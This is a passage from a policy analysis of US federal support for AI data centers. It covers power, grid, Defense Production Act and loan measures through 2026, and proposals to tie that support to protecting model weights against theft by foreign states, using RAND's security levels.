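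For the 2030s, CSIS favored nuclear power much more strongly than the Institute for Progress. It proposed "nuclear computation hubs", each with a 2 GW data center and at least 2 GW of reactors. The hubs would get loan guarantees, site-preparation grants and help with transmission costs. DOE would also sign contracts to buy the power in advance and later resell the contracts to companies or utilities, with a target of 10 GW of reactors under construction by 2030. But DOE would pay market prices and would not insure developers against cost overruns, the risk utilities feared most after Vogtle.

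### Clean power and firm power

Biden's rule on hour-by-hour clean power allowed gas plants only if they had carbon capture, which Fist thought nobody could install in time. The Institute for Progress argued that geothermal plants and small reactors would also come too late, so gas would have to supply much of the power at first. CSIS wanted the rule scrapped for similar reasons.

The objection is convincing for nuclear power, given the order's 2027 deadline, but less so for solar with batteries, which Fist himself recommended. A developer with enough land could probably have met the rule that way. The power would have cost more, but the owner of such expensive chips might well have accepted that. The rule would have been much harder to meet in cloudier or more crowded places.

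Trump's order replaced the rule with a preference for steady power sources, including gas. The institutes got the change they wanted on gas. But the order did not favor solar and batteries, which CSIS had expected to supply much of the new power before 2030.

### The Defense Production Act in 2026

Neither president's data center order used the DPA for power equipment, but on 20 April 2026, nine months after signing his order, Trump signed five determinations under Title III of the act. The determinations, listed in Akin's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action*, let DOE support energy projects with loan guarantees, purchase commitments and cost sharing.

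The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026) covers transformers, power lines, substations, circuit breakers and the steel for transformer cores. In it, Trump found that American industry could not supply them in time without federal help. Another, *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), covers large energy projects and includes "early-stage risk mitigation financing instruments". Trump blamed "financing risks, regulatory delays, and market barriers" for the shortage of such projects.

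That is very close to the cost of uncertainty, and the best match between the institute's financial proposals and federal policy. It is still weak evidence that the institute influenced policy, because anyone who finances power plants would name the same problems. Neither determination mentions AI or data centers, and both cite Trump's January 2025 declaration of an energy emergency, which predates Part III.

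The determinations did not include the priority orders the institute wanted. They place no direct requirements on companies, according to Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*, so they don't move anyone up a manufacturer's queue. Neither the grid determination nor the one on large projects mentions gas turbines, whose shortage worried Fist and Datta most. Turbine factories could still be eligible for support, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Invokes Wartime Powers to Fund New Energy Projects*.

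### Loans and grants

| Date in 2026 | Federal support | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February | Loans to two Southern Company subsidiaries | $26.5 billion |
| May | Cost-shared funding for small modular reactors | More than $94 million |
| June | DPA money for 13 coal plants and a coal export terminal | Up to $500 million |
| September | Upgrades to existing transmission | $1.9 billion |
| September and October | DPA money for transmission in Alaska, Virginia and West Virginia | Announced as an intention |
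| October | Factories for grid equipment | More than $230 million on offer |

The loans to Southern Company, a gas and electric utility, are the largest in the department's history and will fund new or upgraded plants supplying several gigawatts of power in Georgia and Alabama, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOE gives $26.5 billion loan, largest ever, for energy projects* (2026). DOE's first loan under Trump also went to an established utility, AEP, which received $1.6 billion for its grid, according to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*. These loans will add power, but Fist and Datta wanted public money for technologies that banks would not finance. The awards in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards $94 Million to American Companies* (2026) fit that purpose better, though they are split among eight companies.

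Reusing coal sites was a more popular idea. Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues at RAND thought the Rockport plant in Indiana could offer 4.2 GW of firm capacity by 2030, almost enough for one of the institute's giant clusters. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity* (2026) describes coal funding that includes up to $425 million for power plant projects and up to $75 million for the export terminal. The Institute for Progress had wanted cleaner and more efficient plants on old coal sites. CSIS had predicted that most owners would keep their coal plants open for commercial reasons, so some of the subsidy may go to plants that would have stayed open anyway.

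The transmission grants are closer to what CSIS proposed. CSIS had asked DOE to spend the remaining $2.4 billion of a Biden-era grid fund on high-voltage projects that would connect data centers sooner. DOE's notice, *Speed to Power through Accelerated Reconductoring*, offers money from the same fund to replace wires and make other upgrades on existing lines. DOE expects the chosen projects to add 23 GW of grid capacity (Howland 2026, *Advanced transmission projects get $1.9B in DOE funding*). The program's name echoes "speed-to-power", the central phrase of the CSIS report, but data center developers already used the phrase, so DOE could easily have taken it from them.

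As that fund ran out, DOE turned to DPA money for the grid (Boudreau, *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*, 2026). One project is in the state where CSIS most wanted new lines (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project*, 2026). Another has no obvious connection with AI (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project*, 2026). The department justified both on national defense grounds.

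Another of Trump's orders may make the equipment shortage worse. In August 2026 he declared an emergency over grid security and restricted imports of grid equipment, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). Lawyers expected the order to make power projects slower and more expensive, according to Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos*. Factories that receive grants under the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity* (2026) may eventually replace some imports, but companies have to expand them first.

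### Connecting data centers to the grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected a plan to supply a data center directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to McGeady and colleagues, FERC ruled on narrow technical grounds and left the general question open. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW, a matter mostly left to states and utilities. That December, FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers beside power plants, with new options for customers who limit how much power they draw from the grid.

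Power supply matters as much as the rules. RAND counted plans for about 300 GW of new generation by 2030, half of it behind the meter. After allowing for canceled projects, retiring plants and unreliable supply, it expected only 82 GW of additional usable capacity, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?*. Behind-the-meter plants would provide 49 GW of this and the grid 33 GW, which supports Fist and Datta's early preference for on-site power.

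The total is close to the 80 GW of data centers that CSIS thought could open by 2030, but homes and factories will need some of the new power. Most of the planned grid additions are also in Texas, and some other regions could lose capacity. According to RAND's *To Meet AI Energy Demands* (2025), each percentage point of improvement in project completion rates adds about 5 GW.

RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates what reforms could add by 2030:

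| Reform | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Faster permits and better use of federal land | 16–54 GW |
| Faster grid connections, especially at existing plants | 65–130 GW |
| Getting more from existing power lines | 0–7 GW |
| Backup and on-site generation during shortages | 11–106 GW |
| Total | 92–297 GW |

Permits account for less than a fifth of the total at either end of the range, although both presidents' orders focused on them. The largest and most dependable gain comes from grid connections. For example, a gas plant that runs only at peak times leaves its connection mostly unused, and a solar farm or battery next to it could share the line without the usual long study.

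The upper total is optimistic because it adds up the best result for every reform, and over a third of it comes from generators that would help mainly in emergencies. They can keep the grid running on its worst days, which lets utilities accept more customers, but they don't supply a data center all year. RAND also warns that the reforms depend on one another, since a quick permit helps little if the plant then waits years to connect to the grid.

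### Household bills

Average household electricity prices rose by more than twice the rate of inflation in 2025, after roughly tracking it since 2019, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026). They attribute the rise to several regional pressures, including work to strengthen the grid, rather than to demand alone. The link to tight supply is clearer in PJM's territory. The price of guaranteeing enough capacity there rose tenfold between 2024 and 2025 and added about $20 a month to bills in affected areas, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Grid Policy for the AI Demand Surge*.

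The foundation concludes from this that more data centers should join the grid, because a large customer helps pay for lines and maintenance that households would otherwise fund alone. CSIS prefers fully separate campuses because households can't be charged for a grid they don't share. Which approach is better for households depends on whether a data center pays for the new plants and lines it requires. If it does, connecting it can lower their bills. Otherwise, they are better off without it. Even a separate campus can raise prices indirectly, because it competes for the same turbines and gas.

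CSIS also wanted federal money to cover grid projects that serve the AI race. Households would then pay for these projects through their taxes instead of their electricity bills. This is fairer than putting the whole cost on one region's bills, though making the AI companies pay would be fairer still.

### Emissions and stranded gas plants

A 5 GW cluster powered all year by efficient gas plants would emit about 17 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, at roughly 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. IFP suggested in Part II that carbon capture could cut a gas plant's emissions by around 90 percent. But no American plant of the relevant kind had yet used it at full scale, and Fist himself had argued against Biden's rule because carbon capture would not be ready. Some AI companies promised to add clean power to the grid later to make up for burning gas now. That would work only if the clean plants were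 built and would not have been built anyway.

Gas plants are also a risk for their owners. A plant takes about 20 years to pay for itself. In that time, the data center's owner will replace its chips around four times, and can move to a site with cheaper power each time. Fist told ChinaTalk that gas would probably be obsolete within about ten years.

Connecting the plant to the grid reduces this risk because its owner can sell the power to someone else. That works only if the owner can get a connection, and many companies built on site to avoid needing one. A plant that is already paid for can also stay competitive for a long time because its owner has to cover only fuel and upkeep, while a rival building a new plant has to recover its full cost. The risk is greatest for plants ordered late in the boom, at high turbine prices. If a regulated utility owns them, its customers may have to cover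 the losses.

### The value of speed

Of the recommendations, priority orders depend most on AGI arriving soon. They divert turbines from other buyers, so they make sense only if delaying a data center does far more harm than delaying a utility. A government that expected AGI by 2028 might believe this, and would have little use for a turbine that arrived in 2030. If it expected AI to grow like earlier industries, it would do better to help manufacturers expand and let buyers wait their turn.

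Loans for geothermal plants and reactors are worth more on a long timeline, because the first plants are expensive and the benefit comes from the cheaper ones built later. Grid reform is useful on any timeline. Coal plants and rented generators can cover a shortage of a few years, but they are an expensive way to meet demand that lasts for decades. The Trump administration financed coal plants, grid upgrades and utilities, all of which it could justify without AI. None of the DPA measures it announced in 2026 gave data centers priority for turbines.

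## Security requirements in exchange for federal help

The Institute for Progress wanted AI companies that took federal help with permits, loans or turbines to be required to protect their models against theft by foreign states, above all China. Biden's order included a version of this requirement in its lease terms, but Trump revoked the order before the Energy Department had invited proposals for any site. Trump's own order has no model security requirements for developers.

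### What a thief would take

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model cheaply and ignore the limits its developer placed on it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent to process 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, with the finished model.

Fist and Datta took their threat assessment from that report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing employees and armed break-ins. They scored how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, then defined a security level (SL) for each class.

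| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The same states on their top-priority operations |

At SL3, employees can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard. At SL4, the weights sit on isolated machines, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. The limit works because the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. At one megabyte a second, a single terabyte takes about 12 days to copy, which gives security staff that long to notice the theft.

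In October 2024, IFP proposed SL4 as an "ambitious but likely attainable goal" for the next clusters, with plans to go further later. Part III calls for protection against "the most sophisticated attackers" without naming a level. That could mean SL4 or SL5, and a company would want to know which before accepting the terms.

The evidence about such attackers is limited. RAND's experts largely agreed on what amateurs and criminals can do, but they agreed much less on what states can do, and the plan depends on state capabilities. The thefts that Fist and Datta describe include a hacker who got design details from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and a former Google engineer charged with taking AI trade secrets for two Chinese firms. None of their examples is a foreign government stealing the weights of a leading model. This is only mildly reassuring, because many national security experts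 told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### Both sides of the bargain

The Institute for Progress would have companies follow existing federal standards for defense contractors, cloud services, software development and security hardware. Companies would also adopt the strictest form of "zero trust", in which each person can access only the data their task requires.

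This list would leave a data center well short of the goal. RAND places the software standard at SL2 and the defense contractor rules at SL3. Of the items that appear in both documents, only strict zero trust belongs to SL4. Fist and Datta concede that existing standards "do not provide a complete and well-targeted set of security measures", so they also want the government to help directly:

- Intelligence agencies would warn companies about weaknesses and help design secure data centers.
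- The FBI and other agencies would screen people in sensitive jobs and watch for insider threats.
- Agencies would track shipments of equipment and inspect devices before they entered a data center.
- Government hackers would regularly attack the data centers to find weaknesses.
- The national laboratories and military research agencies would develop better hardware security.

The institute cites as precedents electric grid grants that came with cybersecurity requirements and the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories and lets the Commerce Department take back money from companies that break its conditions. These examples are good evidence that the government can attach security terms to its money, but poor evidence that the terms keep foreign states out. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign governments can penetrate the country's critical infrastructure,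 and concludes that the security requirements for that infrastructure are not enough.

### The market-failure argument

According to the Institute for Progress, companies spend too little on security for two reasons. A company that spends enough to stop China's best hackers may fall behind rivals that don't. And much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public rather than the company.

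To illustrate the second reason, suppose strong security costs a company $1 billion, including lost time, and cuts the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion.

Benefit to the company: 0.2 × $2 billion = $0.4 billion

Benefit to everyone, including the company: 0.2 × $12 billion = $2.4 billion

The company won't spend $1 billion on security that saves it $0.4 billion, although the country would gain if it did. If the government offers permits and loans worth more than $0.6 billion on condition that the company buys the security, the company should accept.

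The argument about rivals fits this bargain less well, because the bargain binds only the companies that accept it, while a rule for every developer would put them all at the same disadvantage. The three largest sites of late 2026 are all on private land and already have power. Their owners could turn down the help, skip the security requirements and keep competing. The companies most likely to accept are those short of electricity, and they may not have the models most worth stealing. Congress could require strong security of every developer, but Fist and Datta were writing a program that a president could start without Congress.

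IFP's evidence that companies underinvest in security is also weaker than its theory. It quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that most technology companies are far from making models hard to steal, and notes that the CIA, the National Security Agency, Google and Microsoft have all lost sensitive assets. But the two spy agencies have no commercial rivals, so their losses show that security is hard, not that incentives are weak. Fist and Datta recognize both problems. Making security a condition of a loan can fix the incentive, but only direct government help would do much about the lack of expertise.

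### If models were ordinary products

The made-up example depends heavily on the $10 billion of harm to everyone else. If a model mainly writes code and answers customers' questions, most of the loss from a theft falls on its owner, who already has a reason to prevent it. If the harm to others were only $1 billion, the total benefit of strong security would be 0.2 × $3 billion = $0.6 billion, and the government would be paying companies to buy security that costs more than it is worth.

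Gas turbines and power lines would still be useful in that world, so this part of the plan depends more on AI becoming powerful than the rest does. RAND makes the assumption explicit in its report, which says that sufficient security will require investments "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be" *if* AI systems rapidly become more capable over the next few years. Fist and Datta quote the same words in Parts II and III of their series but leave out the condition, though Fist attached a similar one when he spoke on ChinaTalk.

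Timing matters too, because a stolen model loses its value quickly. IFP's yearly trends, a threefold gain from better training methods and 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, together make a model of the same ability much cheaper to train:

3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times cheaper after one year

4.5 × 4.5 ≈ 20 times cheaper after two years

At those rates, a rival with the chips and the know-how could match a $1 billion model two years later for about $50 million. Strong security therefore protects a lead of a few years. That lead could be decisive if the next models automate research or carry out large cyberattacks on their own, but it would matter far less if AI improves slowly.

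A think tank can consider AI momentous without demanding security measures. FDD calls AI nearly as profound as the dawn of the nuclear age and warns at length about China, yet its comment on data centers on Energy Department land proposes no security terms for developers. It even calls for the national laboratories to share data and computing power with private firms.

### Cost, delay and foreign researchers

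Adding security requirements could defeat the purpose of a plan designed for speed. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $11,250 per chip per year, leaving a million installed chips idle for a month would waste about $940 million. A background check or inspection that delayed a finished cluster of that size by six months would cost its owner more than $5 billion.

If federal help brings power six months sooner to a cluster whose owner has already bought the chips, it saves the owner the same $5 billion, which would pay for a great deal of security. The bargain is attractive as long as it saves companies more time than it takes. They would have to trust the government both to speed up the power and to keep any delays short, and its slow permitting gives them good reason to hesitate.

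Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk was most skeptical about staff screening. He thought American labs needed Chinese nationals to win. If the FBI ran counterintelligence checks on every new AI PhD from Berkeley, he said, "we're just not going to have an AI ecosystem". He allowed that there was some middle ground but did not elaborate.

One possible middle ground is to screen only the small group of people who can access a model's full weights. The institute's proposal covers jobs with access to sensitive hardware or data, and RAND notes that most work with a model doesn't require reading its full weights. A lab could therefore let most of its researchers use the model through a restricted interface without screening them. Dropping the checks altogether would leave a large gap in security, because RAND's experts considered insiders a significant risk.

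This would protect the weights much better than the ideas behind them. A model's architecture, the design that exists before training begins, is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take elsewhere, and many more people need to know it. Fist and Datta wanted to protect research as well as finished models, which would require screening far more people. Schneider's objection would then apply in full.

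Schneider also worried that better protection against theft would encourage sabotage. China benefits from leaving the data centers alone as long as it can steal American models, but if it can't and is falling behind, it has more reason to attack the data centers with malware or drones, or to cause a leak in the cooling system. Fist agreed that sabotage was worth preventing and mentioned research on how vulnerable data centers are to cheap drones, but he had no estimate of what a defense would cost. The institute's list includes advice from intelligence agencies on sabotage. Still, putting 5 GW of computing in one region would give an attacker a more valuable target than spreading the same capacity across the country.

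### Biden's lease terms

Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register, applied the bargain to developers that leased land from the Departments of Defense and Energy. Applicants had to submit a security plan, including rules on who and what could enter the site. The departments would weigh security along with 15 other criteria when they chose the winners. As far as the law and the national interest allowed, the leases would then require developers to:

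- follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which would cover model weights
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body in the Commerce Department, to help it study and evaluate models built or run on the site
- report their investors, and limit the role of any that the departments considered a security risk
- take part in regular assessments of what their models meant for national security, and give the government access to the models on terms no worse than market rates

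The second requirement, the order's safety evaluation, would cover national security risks and "other significant risks". But the order didn't set a test that models had to pass or let the AI Safety Institute block a release. The Defense Department also had a year to write stricter rules for protecting computing hardware, with penalties for breaking them. Trump revoked the order about six months before that deadline.

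The Institute for Progress called these requirements a first step that would not adequately protect the most important technology from theft. It didn't say which requirements fell short, but a comparison suggests some that may have.

| | Institute for Progress | EO 14141 | EO 14318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that get federal permitting or financing help | Developers on Defense and Energy land | Nobody |
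| Security standards | A named list, plus new work to fill the gaps | Commerce Department to choose from existing standards and write new guidelines | None |
| Staff | Federal background screening | Applicants propose access rules | None |
| Supply chain | Agencies track and inspect equipment | Covered by the standards | None |
| Government test attacks | Yes | Not in the lease terms | None |
| Evaluation of the models | Not on its list | Yes, by agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None |

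The two plans differ most in who has to comply. Under Biden's order, a company on private land could ignore all of these terms, while the think tank would have applied its conditions to a private site that got a federal loan. The think tank also offered much more practical help. Its complaint about weak standards is harder to assess, because Biden's order told the AI Safety Institute to write security guidelines for training and running the most advanced models, and nobody can know how strict they would have been. Biden asked for more only in evaluating the models themselves.

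### Federal action since July 2025

Trump's order, printed in the Federal Register, treats security mostly as a reason to help a project. A data center can qualify for faster permits because it "protects national security". The order also requires financial support to be consistent with national security and makes leases on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations", which concern the safety of troops and bases. It doesn't require developers to protect their model weights or let the government test their models.

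The departments can still write security terms into a lease on their own authority. The Energy Department, for example, has obvious reasons to control who enters a former uranium plant. It is unclear whether its solicitations or the leases signed since then require more than such access controls. Rules that protect a federal site from its tenant would not necessarily protect the tenant's models from spies. A department could also demand more from one company and then drop the demand for the next.

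The AI Action Plan calls for "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers", according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI 2025). The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the government's standards agency would lead the work, together with industry. These data centers are for military and intelligence use and must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", according to GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

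That sounds like SL5, which is stricter than anything in Biden's order. But it protects only the government's own use of AI. Fist and Datta had pointed out that much of the military's future AI would probably come from models that private firms train in their own data centers. Even if the government guards its copy of a model perfectly, a foreign spy can still try to steal the weights from the company that made it.

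Federal testing of models also continued, but not under the lease terms. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganized the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the House Science Committee (2026). He made it the industry's main government contact for testing and told it to evaluate models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center can therefore do much of the work that Biden's order had planned for data centers on federal land, but Trump's order gives it no authority over the developers there.

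The August 2026 order restricting foreign grid equipment may make it harder to sabotage a data center's power supply, but it does nothing to stop someone from copying a model.

In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out the first revision of a security standard for AI data centers at RAND's highest level. Fist and Datta had been able to list only standards written mostly for other purposes. An agency that wanted to revive their bargain could now start from this one, but it would still need to offer help valuable enough for companies to accept the conditions.
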